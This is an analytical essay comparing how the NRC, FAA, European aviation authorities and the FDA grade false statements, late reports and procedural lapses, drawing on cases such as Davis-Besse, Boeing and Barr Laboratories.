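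#### Correcting the record

The NRC generally takes no action if a company finds and corrects an error before the agency relies on the information or questions it. If the correction comes later, the NRC normally takes some action. If a company discovers an error and doesn't correct it, an honest mistake can become a more serious violation. The NRC does not normally cite a company for a statement that was accurate when the company made it and became wrong only because of new information, provided the company then corrects it.

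The NRC is more lenient about oral statements, since people speak without time to check. It does not normally act on an inaccurate one unless the speaker was at least careless about the truth or was an official giving the NRC significant information.

### When a false statement is material

Before the NRC can grade a false statement, it has to decide whether the statement broke a rule. 10 CFR 50.9 requires information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." The rule covers what reactor operators send to the NRC and the records they must keep at the plant, even if no inspector ever reads them. Because it excludes immaterial errors, whether a false statement breaks the rule depends largely on what "material" means.

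The leading nuclear case is the Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). Virginia Electric had applied to build reactors at North Anna, Virginia, and had made false statements about a geological fault at the site. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a licensing board within the NRC found 12 false statements, made between 1968 and 1973, and imposed $60,000 in fines, its most severe penalties up to that time. The Commission then held the company liable for seven statements and reduced the fine to $32,500.

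Everyone agreed that the company had believed its statements when it made them. In a separate proceeding, the NRC's appeal board had ruled that the site was stable and that the plant could operate there without undue risk. The company was still liable under three Commission rulings: a statement is material if "a reasonable staff member should consider the information in question in doing his job"; the company need not know that a statement is false; and silence about an important issue can count as a false statement. The Fourth Circuit accepted all three. An environmental group argued that the fine was too small, but the court upheld it, citing the company's lack of any intent to deceive.

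The Commission did clear the company over two statements about a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held that opinion and had investigated properly. An expert opinion that turns out to be wrong is therefore not necessarily a false statement.

Courts use a similar test for false statements to other parts of the US government. Its best-known formulation comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988), in which the government wanted to strip Juozas Kungys of his citizenship because he had lied about when and where he was born. A majority of the Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation is material if it has a "natural tendency" to affect the official decision. The justices took this standard from lower courts' readings of other federal laws against lying to officials.

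Under this test, a false statement can be material even if it influenced or misled nobody, according to the Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*. Suppose an inspector sees a crack in a valve on Monday, and on Tuesday the company files a report stating that the valve has no cracks. The report misleads nobody, but it is material because such a statement would tend to influence a decision about the valve.

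Yet the test doesn't make every lie material. Three of the eight justices who decided *Kungys* went on to consider the false date and place of birth in Kungys's 1954 application for citizenship, and concluded that the government had not shown them to be material. His date and place of birth had no bearing on whether he qualified, and the government had not shown that the true ones would have led officials to facts that did.

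The Commission's wording in the Virginia Electric case may be slightly broader, since a staff member might need to consider a fact that would be unlikely to change the decision. But both tests depend on the kind of information involved, and neither requires proof that the regulator was misled. The NRC considers whether it actually relied on the information when it later chooses a severity level. So a company can break the rule without misleading anyone, but may receive a lower grade because no one was misled.

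### Davis-Besse

The NRC had to apply both ideas after workers discovered severe corrosion in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had let boric acid build up on the reactor vessel head, the thick steel lid over the fuel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can form a crust and eat into the steel if the water leaks. Leaks can start at the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the head.

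The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) sets out what happened. In 1996 the plant's staff recorded that they could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the head through its small openings. The company had planned a modification to give them full access but had not installed it by 2000. During a refueling shutdown that April, workers removed part of the crust. An engineer signed a log stating that they had cleaned the head "without deviation," and another record stated that the deposits were gone and an inspection had found no damage. In fact, the workers had left deposits behind and inspected only the areas they had cleaned. The reactor restarted on May 18, 2000.

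In 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy replied on September 4 that the narrow space above the head did not impede a proper visual inspection. It reported "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000 and no visible evidence of leaking nozzles. It did not mention that thick deposits had blocked access to the metal in 1998 and 2000, so some nozzles could not be inspected. On October 17 it added that a 1996 inspection had found no leakage, although nobody had inspected every nozzle that year.

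The NRC had recommended that plants at risk shut down for inspection by December 31, 2001. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the agency, relying partly on these answers, let the reactor run until February 16, 2002. Workers found the damage about three weeks after the shutdown. *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010), a blog post on a later court case, describes five cracked nozzles and a football-sized cavity. Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008) reports that the acid had corroded most of the way through six inches of steel, and calls it the worst corrosion ever found at a US reactor. The plant stayed shut for more than two years.

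In April 2005 the NRC proposed fines of $5.45 million. In its news release, the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), the agency called this the largest single fine it had ever proposed. It graded the main violations as follows:

| Violation | Grade | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a leak through the head | Red | $5,000,000 |
| False records of the 2000 cleaning (willful) | Level I | $110,000 |
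| False and incomplete answers to the NRC in 2001 (willful) | Level I | $120,000 |
| Closing internal reports on the deposits without finding their cause (willful) | Level II | $110,000 |
| Not fully cleaning and inspecting the head (willful) | Level II | $110,000 |
| False records in 1998 about deposits and corrosion (not willful) | Level III | None |
| False statements in a 1993 record and a 2000 audit (not willful) | Level IV | None |

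The NRC fined the company only $230,000 for the two level I violations, the false cleaning records and the false answers. That was less than a twentieth of what the company paid for the leak, partly because the law capped the fine for each violation at $110,000 or $120,000 a day. The fines therefore understate how seriously the NRC took the false statements, which it had given its highest severity level.

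The table also shows that the NRC can grade similar falsehoods very differently. In the same year, the engineer's log and the audit report both claimed that workers had thoroughly cleaned the head, and the auditors praised the engineers' persistence. The NRC included the log in a level I violation but the audit report in a level IV one. It considered the cleaning records willfully false and believed it would have issued an order if it had known the truth about the leak.

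#### Was the NRC misled?

FirstEnergy paid in full. In *Reply to a Notice of Violation*, company president Leidich (2005) admitted that the cleaning records were misleading but denied the violation over the 2001 answers. The company argued that any deficiency in the early letters came from "communication by committee." It maintained that it had provided all the relevant information before the NRC agreed to the later shutdown date, and that the agency "was not misled."

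Even if that were true, it would not be a complete defense. The company's answer about whether anyone could inspect the nozzles was capable of influencing a decision about when to inspect them, so it was material when the company sent it. Better information later in the autumn could reduce the harm, and under the current policy a prompt correction might have avoided enforcement. But the NRC found that it had relied partly on the company's answers.

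The company had a better argument about the grade. The NRC justified level I by saying that it would have acted immediately if it had known about the leak. But Leidich maintained that the company's staff did not know about it either, because they blamed the deposits on leaks from bolted joints higher up. On that account, a truthful answer would have described a thick crust and nozzles that nobody could see, not a known leak. The NRC might then have ordered a shutdown or asked urgent questions. Under today's examples, a willful violation would be level I if the response would have been a shutdown order and level II if it would have been urgent questions. Asking what the NRC would have done with the information the company actually had is fairer than asking what it would have done with the whole truth, but the answer is harder to determine.

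Prosecutors also charged individuals. A jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the cleaning, on three counts, including concealing material information, and acquitted him on two counts of making false statements, Claims Journal reported. The NRC had already banned him from the industry for five years. In *USA v. David Geisen* (2010), the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld another employee's convictions for concealing a material fact and making a false statement to the NRC. Geisen's sentence included four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

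### Late but true, false but harmless

Davis-Besse was easy to grade in one respect, because the false statements hid real damage. An accurate report filed late or a false record about working equipment is harder to grade.

A late report harms oversight if the NRC would have acted during the delay. Hospitals must report certain errors in radiation treatment, and a late report is a level IV violation if it does not affect the NRC's response. But if a hospital or other user of nuclear materials fails to give a notice that is due immediately or within 24 hours, the violation is normally level III, because the short deadline is meant to let the NRC respond at once.

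The operator in the earlier example finds a cracked valve, says nothing and replaces it two months later. If the omission was not willful, its grade depends on what the NRC would have done had it known. The lapse is level II if the agency would have ordered a shutdown, level III if it would have made substantial inquiries at other plants with the same valve, and level IV if it would only have added the valve to its next inspection. This seems right as a measure of harm to oversight, but the operator does the same thing in all three cases and could not have known the grade when it decided not to report.

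Suppose a technician signs a record saying he tested a backup pump on Monday, when he did not. A colleague tests it on Thursday and it works. The false record added no risk, and if the NRC had known on Monday, it would probably only have made sure that somebody ran the test. Judged only by its effect on the NRC's decisions, the lapse is level IV at most.

That seems too lenient. If the technician signed 400 other test records over the previous two years, the plant and the NRC no longer know which of those tests took place, even though this pump works. Grading the lapse only by what the NRC would have done about the pump leaves out most of this harm. Under the policy, the grade would probably rise because the act was deliberate, although the NRC can be more lenient when a junior employee acted alone. Drug regulators also take falsified records seriously, because they rely on records to show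 that a medicine is safe.

The generator test from the beginning can also become a case of harm to oversight. If operators run the test three days late and record the true date, the NRC still has accurate information about the plant. If a supervisor backdates the record, the generator is no less reliable, but the NRC can no longer tell from the record that the test was late.

### The paperwork objection

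A company could fairly complain that this approach creates unnecessary paperwork. Almost any document at a reactor might interest a reasonable staff member, and an honest error can be a violation, so a cautious company will check every sentence several times and report things that nobody needs to know. This may take engineers away from the equipment. The Virginia Electric case supports the complaint, because the company was fined for statements it believed were true, about a site that the NRC considered safe.

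Under the policy, a process violation is not automatically significant. Staff can call a trivial one minor, and they will generally ignore an error that the company corrects before anyone relies on it. These provisions limit severity, but they do less to reduce the work of avoiding violations, because the company has to check its documents before it knows which errors will matter.

Changes to reactor inspections in 2026 sharpened the contrast. Since May, inspectors have normally treated a skipped pump test as minor, and left it out of their public reports, if the pump turns out to be fine. But if the same plant fails to send a report that would have led the NRC to widen its next inspection, it commits a level IV violation, which inspectors do write up.

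## Effect on safety and fault: how aviation authorities grade violations

In its guidance to enforcement staff, the FAA explains that a missed equipment inspection may be more hazardous the longer it is overdue, but is no less hazardous because the inspector eventually finds nothing wrong. The NRC's reactor inspectors, by contrast, do count such a result in the company's favor. The FAA can grade strictly because it first decides whether to punish at all, and it can settle an honest lapse with a correction.

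### Correcting or punishing

The lenient route, called compliance action, is part of the FAA Compliance Program. The FAA reasons that many violations come from flawed procedures, simple mistakes, misunderstandings or rusty skills, which a fine does little to fix. Instead, the inspector and the violator agree on a remedy, such as retraining a pilot or rewriting a procedure. The inspector records what went wrong, why, what the violator did about it and whether that worked. A compliance action is not a finding of violation, but the FAA will consider it if the same person breaks a rule again.

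To qualify, a violator must be willing and able to comply. A willing violator accepts responsibility, shares information openly so that the FAA can find the cause, and promptly makes or agrees to any necessary changes. An able one has the money, staff, equipment and knowledge to make those changes, or can acquire the knowledge while making them. So the choice depends heavily on how people behave after the lapse.

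If FAA staff conclude that compliance action will not work, they can take administrative action by issuing a warning notice or a letter of correction, neither of which is a finding of violation. A warning notice contains the facts and a request for future compliance. A letter of correction also records a specific remedy that the recipient has agreed to complete by a deadline.

Staff must refer a case to the FAA's lawyers for possible legal enforcement, instead of using either route, if the violation was intentional or reckless, if the violator failed to complete an agreed correction, or if a law requires legal action. They must also refer it if the conduct created or threatened an unacceptable risk and the head of the responsible office decides that nothing milder would be enough. Senior officials can still choose administrative action in unusual cases, unless a law requires legal action,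 but they must explain to the lawyers in writing why legal action would do no good.

Intent therefore rules out lenient treatment more readily than danger does. Any intentional violation goes to the lawyers, however trivial, while a careless one can create a real risk and still end in retraining. This makes sense for a program that relies on candor, since an agreement with somebody who knowingly broke the rules is worth less. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on an early judgment about what somebody was thinking.

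The FAA generally has six months to begin a punitive suspension and two years to begin most fines. These deadlines could pass before a slow correction is finished, so staff can ask the violator to agree to extend them. If the violator then fails to carry out the correction, staff recommend legal enforcement for the original violation and for any later ones that the correction would have prevented. If the violator carries out the correction in full but it does not work, the FAA is more lenient, and the result may just be another attempt at correction.

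#### Drone violations since 2026

On January 21, 2026, the FAA ended lenient treatment for some drone operators by issuing Change 13 to its enforcement order. The FAA (2026) was acting on a June 2025 executive order that called for full enforcement against operators who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or use a drone to further another crime. The aviation magazine Flying reports that the change also covers operators who show a lack of care, judgment or responsibility. They can be fined up to $75,000 and lose all their pilot certificates, often for a single event. Under the general policy in the 2022 order, the FAA did not usually add a fine when it revoked a pilot's certificate.

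The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026) describes Change 13 as a special emphasis program, which the FAA uses when it wants tougher enforcement in one area. In 2021 the agency used one for airline passengers who assaulted or threatened crew members, and ruled out compliance and administrative action in those cases.

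A blanket rule of this kind also covers minor cases, such as an operator who misreads a map and briefly flies into restricted airspace with no other aircraft nearby. In April 2026 the FAA launched a program to resolve certain minor drone violations more quickly (FAA, 2026). The agency probably had little choice once so many cases had to go through legal enforcement.

### Four steps to a fine

Once the FAA decides to punish a violation, its lawyers look up the violation's severity in a table and decide how culpable the violator was. They combine the two in a matrix, then find the matching range of fines or suspensions for that type of violator. They start at the middle of the range and move up or down for the circumstances of the case.

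Severity runs from level 1, the least serious, to level 3, the most serious. This is the reverse of the NRC's numbering.

The FAA grades culpability as careless, reckless or intentional. A violation is careless if the violator took less care than a reasonable person or certificate holder would have taken in the same position. It is reckless if the violator grossly disregarded safety or a safety standard, or was deliberately indifferent to it. It is intentional if the violator acted deliberately and knew the act was prohibited. The FAA regards its rules as the minimum acceptable standard of conduct, so it treats every violation as at least careless.

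For a large company, the matrix and the fines for a single act look like this:

| FAA severity level | Careless | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low: $3,000 to $9,500 | Moderate: $9,500 to $20,500 |
| 2 | Moderate: $9,500 to $20,500 | High: $20,500 to $28,500 |
| 3 | High: $20,500 to $28,500 | Maximum: $28,500 to $37,377 |

These amounts come from the November 2022 text of the order. The top figure was the legal maximum in March 2022. Each violation is subject to the maximum in force on the day it happened, so a recent violation can carry a higher penalty.

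Small companies face lower fines. For an airline with no more than five pilots and five aircraft, most fines run from $1,000 in the low range to $14,950 in the maximum range. The FAA usually suspends individuals' certificates instead of fining them. These suspensions last 20 to 60 days in the low range and 150 to 270 days in the maximum range. The FAA prefers to fine companies because suspending an airline would strand its passengers.

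In this matrix, recklessness or intent counts as much as one level of severity. A careless level 3 violation and a deliberate level 2 violation lead to the same range, so no one can tell from a $25,000 fine alone whether the company did something dangerous carelessly or something less dangerous deliberately. But investigators have to analyze severity and culpability separately in the case report, so the FAA can still tell the two apart. That is harder with an NRC severity level, which already includes willfulness.

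### Three degrees of effect on safety

For many rules, the FAA sets the severity level by asking how the violation could affect safety. It uses three categories:

- **Technical noncompliance** (usually level 1): the violation could not realistically kill or seriously injure anyone, or do severe damage. Such an outcome may be possible in theory, but the likelihood is remote.
- **Potential effect on safety** (level 2): one of those outcomes could realistically occur, but would not often occur in the particular facts and circumstances of the case.
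- **Likely effect on safety** (level 3): one of those outcomes "may occur more often."

The FAA uses "likely" to mean that an accident would be more frequent than in the middle category, even if it is still improbable. It gives no figure for how frequent that is. Repair shops don't have risk models like those for reactors, so a verbal scale may be the best that inspectors can do, though it leaves them plenty of room to disagree.

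Violations of the same rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the rule was protecting. Suppose a repair shop's manual requires a second mechanic to check every job before the aircraft leaves, and on three jobs nobody does. If the first job was replacing a passenger's reading light, the missed check is probably a technical noncompliance. If the second was servicing one of an airliner's eight main brakes, the missed check has a potential effect on safety, because a bad brake could contribute to an accident but usually would not. If the third was reconnecting the cables that make the aircraft climb and descend, the missed check has a likely effect on safety.

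The FAA uses the same three categories for faulty maintenance, missing equipment, unairworthy aircraft, and breaches of an airport's operating manual or a space launch license.

#### Lapses with a fixed level

Many other procedural violations have a fixed level, whatever their effect in the particular case:

| Procedural violation | FAA severity level |
|---|---|
| Making an incomplete or improper entry in a maintenance record | 1 |
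| Making no entry in a maintenance record | 2 |
| Repair shop fails to ensure that test equipment is calibrated on schedule | 2 |
| Repair shop reports a defect late | 2 |
| Repair shop does not report a defect | 3 |
| Launch company files a required report late, with no anomaly present | 1 |
| Launch company files a required report late, with an anomaly present | 2 |
| Airport keeps no record of its own safety inspections | 2 |
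| Airport does not make that record available | 3 |

The FAA's table generally ranks late or incomplete information as less serious than missing information, and it puts withholding a record from the FAA at the top. The NRC reaches somewhat similar results by asking what it would have done if it had known the truth. The FAA's table is easier to apply because nobody has to work out what the regulator would have done. But it is also cruder, because an incomplete entry is level 1 even if the next mechanic needs the missing detail.

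Some of the rankings are hard to explain. An airline crew that fails to use a checklist commits a level 1 violation, while a mechanic who does a job properly but doesn't write it down commits a level 2 violation. Flying a crewed aircraft into a restricted area is a level 1 violation, but flying a small drone there is level 3. The FAA says only that it sets the levels based on experience and expertise, and that its lawyers can depart from them in unusual circumstances.

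#### No credit for luck

A repair shop that sends a torque wrench for calibration three days late commits a level 2 violation, even if the wrench turns out to have been accurate all along. The length of the delay can affect the fine, because the FAA considers how far the violator strayed from the requirement. Its lawyers may also consider conditions that make some violations more dangerous, such as bad weather or heavy traffic. But the FAA calls it "fortuitous" whether a violation causes harm or whether a missed inspection would have found a problem, and it counts neither for or against the violator. If harm did occur, the FAA can still use it as evidence of what the violator should have foreseen.

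This is a fair way to judge people, because a technician who skips a calibration doesn't know whether the wrench would have passed. It also gives the shop a reason to calibrate its other wrenches on time, since a good result later won't excuse a missed calibration. The drawback is that the FAA will rate many harmless lapses as fairly serious.

That has less effect than it would at the NRC, because the FAA uses its severity levels only after it has decided to punish. If the shop admits the delay and fixes its calendar, the case will probably end in a compliance action. FAA staff still enter the lapse, its cause and its correction in a database. The NRC can also excuse such a lapse, but its inspectors normally leave it out of their reports.

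### A missing maintenance entry

Suppose a mechanic at a large airline replaces a hydraulic pump correctly but makes no entry in the maintenance record. That omission is a level 2 violation. If the airline was careless, the matrix gives a moderate sanction, which for a large company is $9,500 to $20,500. The lawyers start at the midpoint, $15,000. If the airline acted intentionally, the sanction is high, from $20,500 to $28,500, and they start at $24,500.

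The FAA then adjusts the fine within the range based on the circumstances. It lowers the fine for an inadvertent lapse, meaning one caused by inattention rather than a conscious choice. An airline's clean record does not reduce the fine, because the FAA expects a clean record. The FAA also holds airlines to the highest standard of safety, which can only raise the fine. By law, each day or flight can count as a separate violation, so the total can be much larger.

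The mechanic and the airline may also differ in culpability. If the mechanic skipped the entry to go home early and no manager knew, the mechanic's violation is intentional and the suspension would be 90 to 150 days. The airline is still liable for the violation, but it may only have been careless. If a supervisor had told mechanics to skip entries so that flights could leave on time, the airline would be much more culpable. The FAA considers what managers knew, how far they took part, and whether anyone had warned them.

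Intent matters more than the $9,500 difference between the two starting points suggests. A careless airline that cooperates may not be graded under the matrix at all and may pay nothing, whereas an intentional violation must go to the FAA's lawyers. An intentional violation can also bring a more severe sanction than those in the matrix. If the mechanic left out the entry to hide something important, such as the use of an unapproved part, the FAA could treat the omission as knowing concealment of a material fact. It generally revokes a certificate for a single act of that kind, as it does for an intentionally false entry.

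### Records about dangerous goods

Companies that ship dangerous goods by air face a separate six-level scale. For most goods, the level depends on how dangerous the material is, how much of it there was and whether the packaging met the rules. Shipments linked to certain accidents or injuries go straight to level 6. The FAA uses another table for training and record-keeping violations, such as a lost training record, because they involve no quantity or packaging to assess. That table has no severity levels, and the penalty range depends only on the company's size and how closely its business involves dangerous goods.

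A large company that regularly ships hazardous goods would pay $12,000 to $23,000 for a record-keeping violation, but $3,000 to $5,000 for a level 1 violation involving a shipment it had declared as hazardous. A missing record can therefore cost several times as much as a faulty shipment, if the shipment was declared and not very dangerous. A large company that does not regularly handle hazardous goods would pay $2,500 to $11,000 for the missing record.

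The FAA defines record-keeping narrowly, as keeping records and making them available on request. If a company never creates the shipping papers that should accompany a package, the FAA grades the failure as part of the shipment. This seems right, because people who handle the package need the papers to know what is inside, while a filed copy mostly helps an inspector afterwards. Failing to create a training record counts as a training violation, for which the law sets a minimum fine ($471 in 2022).

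### Boeing's quality system

In September, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319, largely for failures to follow procedures. It alleged hundreds of violations of the company's quality system, meaning the procedures, checks and records a manufacturer uses to make sure each aircraft matches the approved design. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024 at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at subcontractor Spirit AeroSystems' factory in Wichita, Kansas.

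The case involved more than procedural violations. It included actions related to the accident of January 5, 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The FAA also alleged that Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification and interfered with the independence of safety officials. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes $3.1 Million Boeing Fines*, Boeing had pressed officials to approve aircraft that did not meet the standards so that it could keep to its delivery schedule.

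These violations would get different grades in the FAA's table. A production lapse can be level 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether its effect on the airworthiness of aircraft in service is remote, possible or likely. Unknowingly presenting an aircraft that does not match its approved design is level 3, but a large company that does so knowingly faces a separate penalty range of $800,000 to $1,062,220. Interfering with people the FAA has authorized to act on its behalf at a manufacturer is also level 3.

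The total is a poor guide to how serious a typical violation was. "Hundreds" means at least 200, so the average was at most about $15,700 per violation, roughly the midpoint of the penalty range for a careless level 2 lapse. But the FAA can limit the total when many violations result from a single act or omission, rather than adding up a fine for each one. It said the proposed fine was the most the law allowed.

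Boeing replied that it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had introduced the year before. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *FAA proposes US$3.1 million fine against Boeing for safety violations* reported that the plan was meant to strengthen the company's safety management and quality assurance.

An earlier case was closer to a pure procedural violation. The FAA (2020) proposed two fines totaling $1.25 million over the program under which Boeing employees carry out some of the FAA's work, such as inspecting aircraft. The larger fine, $1,066,655, was for setting up the program with an improper structure. The FAA also alleged that managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on these employees or interfered with their work. An improper reporting line doesn't make an aircraft unsafe by itself, but the FAA relies on these employees to report unsafe aircraft,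 and they are less likely to do so if they answer to the wrong manager.

### Europe's two levels

EASA and Europe's national aviation authorities grade most violations by companies on a two-level scale and do not score fault separately. Level 1 is the more serious, the reverse of the FAA's numbering. Britain uses nearly the same scheme.

The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* reproduces the rule for airlines and other operators, which defines a level 1 finding as a significant non-compliance that "lowers safety or seriously hazards flight safety." The company may have breached the regulations, the terms of its certificate or its own procedures and manuals. The CAA's rule for repair shops, 145.B.350, is almost the same. The version for aircraft factories, the UK CAA's *21.B.225 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, defines a level 2 finding as any non-compliance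 that is not level 1.

Below both levels, inspectors can make an observation if a company complies with the rules but could do better. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 145.B.350(f) Findings and corrective actions; observations*, a company may receive a level 2 finding for overlooking or mishandling observations.

The level determines how quickly the company has to act. After a level 1 finding, the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activity if necessary, and can suspend or revoke the certificate until the company has fixed the problem. After a level 2 finding, the authority sets a deadline of up to three months, which it can extend if it accepts the company's plan to fix the problem. The three months should start when the authority notifies the company in writing, according to the UK CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*. If the company offers no acceptable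 plan or misses the deadline, the authority raises the finding to level 1.

The torque wrench calibrated three days late would normally be a level 2 finding. If the shop then ignored the finding for months, the finding could become level 1 and put the shop's certificate at risk, even though the wrench was still accurate. Under a similar FAA rule, failing to complete an agreed correction leads to legal enforcement.

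Having only two levels reduces arguments over grading, but level 2 covers everything from a missing signature to a fault just short of serious danger. Green findings at US reactors had the same weakness before 2026.

#### Level 1 without proof of danger

In the EU, four kinds of lapse by repair shops are automatically level 1: refusing the authority access to the premises during normal working hours after two written requests, obtaining or keeping a certificate with falsified documents, misusing the certificate through malpractice or fraud, and having no accountable manager (list reprinted by the training company Sassofia, 2023). The authority does not have to show that any aircraft was in danger.

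A company that refuses access stops the authority from collecting proof of danger. If a finding for refused access required that proof, the most dangerous companies would have the most to gain from refusing. The rules printed by the Official Journal of the European Union (2012) also make an operator's certificate valid only as long as the authority has access to check continued compliance. Requiring two written requests first keeps a misunderstanding at the front desk from becoming a level 1 finding.

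Falsified documents undermine the certificate in a different way. Airlines and passengers take a certificate to mean that the authority has checked the company against the requirements. If the company faked the evidence, it may still be competent, but the authority doesn't know whether it ever met the requirements and has good reason to doubt its other documents. Fraudulent use of a genuine certificate is similar, since customers rely on an approval that does not cover what they are getting.

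The accountable manager is the executive with the power to make sure that the company can pay for the required work and does it properly. Without one, the aviation authority may have nobody who can promise a correction and fund it. A missing accountable manager is the most debatable item on the list, because a company whose accountable manager dies suddenly still has mechanics as competent as before. The UK CAA's *Airworthiness finding level and safety severity guidance* accepts that classifying findings can require judgment and uses this case as its example.

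The four automatic findings concern harm to oversight. European authorities presume that these lapses are serious, so unlike the NRC, they don't have to guess what they would have done with better information. This makes the rule quick to apply and hard to dispute. But a company that falsified one date to keep its certificate starts at the same level as one that invented its mechanics' qualifications, and the authority can distinguish between them only by the action it takes next.

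That freedom matters in air traffic control, where closing a control center with aircraft overhead could easily be more dangerous than the violation. Sassofia (2024) explains that a level 1 finding against an air navigation provider can rest on doubts about whether it can operate at all. Even then, the authority may let the service continue during the correction if immediate precautions leave little or no additional risk.

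## Procedure as proof: how drug regulators grade manufacturing lapses

European aviation authorities give falsified documents the worst grade even if no aircraft was in danger. US drug law applies similar reasoning to honest lapses. Under section 351 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make, process, pack or hold it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice (GMP) or are not operated according to it.

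Other parts of the section cover drugs that contain filth, or that are weaker or less pure than they should be, and there the government has to prove a defect in the drug itself. For a breach of GMP, it only has to prove a fault in how the company made the drug. The stored tablets that the chemist tested three days late all passed, but if the delay breached GMP, the batch is legally adulterated, just as it would be if the tablets were moldy.

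Congress added the GMP rule in 1962. In 2012 it made a drug adulterated if the plant's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection.

The statute treats a drug as either adulterated or not, so it doesn't grade lapses. The FDA grades them later, when it decides how to respond.

### The argument for the rule

The case for treating a sound drug as adulterated has three steps:

1. Most tests destroy the units they examine, so a company can test only a small part of each batch.
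2. A few good results reveal little about the rest of the batch, so the main evidence of quality is that the company made every unit by a controlled method.
3. If the company departs from the method, that evidence is gone, and a few good test results cannot replace it.

The claim about testing is mostly right, and it holds for tablets as well as for sterile vials. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in 10,000 contained a dangerous overdose, the company would have to test, and so destroy, about 30,000 tablets for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But some checks don't destroy the product. For example, a camera on a packaging line can inspect the label on every box, which gives the company direct evidence about mislabeling in the whole batch.

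The method is the main evidence of a batch's quality, but a company learns that the method works by testing. To validate a new process, it typically makes at least three batches in a row under close control and tests them far more heavily than usual. Keeping to that method then gives the company reason to believe that later batches resemble the ones it tested. If somebody changes the mixing time without telling anyone, the earlier results may no longer apply.

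The weakest step in the argument is the one from a lapse to lost evidence. An unrecorded change in mixing time can break the link between today's batch and the validated ones. But the statute covers any breach of GMP, even an out-of-date organization chart, which can't break that link. FDA says that the impact depends on the violation and the drug, and that the risk could be minimal. It usually advises patients to keep taking medicines from a plant that broke the rules, because stopping could seriously harm them.

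Recent product tests also suggest that lapses are much more common than bad drugs, at least for the hazards tested. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal year 2025 describes tests of more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 sites for two toxic solvents that have killed children abroad. None exceeded the safety limit. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because the FDA did not single out plants with known lapses and the tests could not detect other problems, such as uneven doses.

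### Barr Laboratories: what counts as a real lapse

In a 1993 case, Judge Alfred Wolin had to decide which lapses in testing and record-keeping breached GMP. Barr Laboratories made about 60 generic drugs at plants in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors had criticized it repeatedly since 1989, and in 1992 they left lists of 75 criticisms at one plant and 47 at the other. The government asked for an injunction, and Wolin heard weeks of conflicting testimony.

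In the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc., et al*, Wolin complained that the regulations were so vague that both sides could read them plausibly. He rejected parts of both readings:

| Question | Government | Barr | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one test result outside the limits mean that the batch failed? | Yes, unless the company can invalidate the result | Only if further tests confirm it | Not if an investigation traces it to a laboratory error, or enough retesting overcomes it |
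| How thoroughly must the company investigate? | A full written review | It depends on the problem | Always in writing, but in more depth for serious problems |
| How many past batches can validate an existing process? | At least ten | Very few, with statistical analysis | No fixed minimum, but five are too few and 20 to 30 are a good target |
| Where should the company sample a powder blend? | In the mixer | In the mixer or the drum | Either, if the samples represent the whole blend |

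The lapse was therefore discarding a bad test result without investigating it, not getting one in the first place. Even for a single bad result, the analyst and a supervisor had to check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument before anyone ran the test again. Wolin accepted that they might never find the cause. In that case the company had to do more retesting, but it had to decide in advance when to stop, because a company that could retest indefinitely could eventually pass almost any batch.

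Wolin also objected to averaging results. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labeled strength and three tests give 89, 89 and 92 percent, the average is 90 and the drug passes, although two of the three results are outside the limits.

#### Good retests, with and without an explanation

The government wanted Barr to recall 15 batches, and Wolin ordered a recall of 12. Two of his decisions show how much depended on the explanation.

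In a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained 64.8 percent of the labeled codeine, below the absolute minimum of 75 percent. Barr tested 50 more, found them all acceptable and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall. The 50 acceptable tablets did not explain the failed one, the product had a history of uneven doses, and Barr had no reason to think that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

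A batch of hydroxyzine capsules also failed tests and then passed. Barr found that the analysts had not followed the written method in the first two rounds of dose-uniformity tests. It investigated thoroughly, considered all the data and documented its reasons, and Wolin let the batch stay on the market. Barr had weaker support for its explanation of a separate problem with the batch, which it attributed to weighing errors without direct evidence, but Wolin accepted that the two problems were unrelated.

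#### Records

Wolin held that analysts must enter results in laboratory notebooks. He called the use of scrap paper "highly irregular and inappropriate," even if somebody later copied the figures into a notebook. An analyst working on a loose sheet can throw away a bad result before anyone else sees it.

He was more lenient about other documents. He disapproved of Barr destroying the minutes of its internal quality reviews, but no regulation required the company to keep them. He also declined to decide whether Barr should have sought approval for certain manufacturing changes, because people in the industry often disagreed about which changes were significant.

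#### The remedy

To get an injunction, the government had to show that Barr had broken the law and was likely to do so again, but not that anyone had been hurt. Wolin found that the problems had persisted through at least four years of FDA criticism and that Barr had improved only when it faced a lawsuit.

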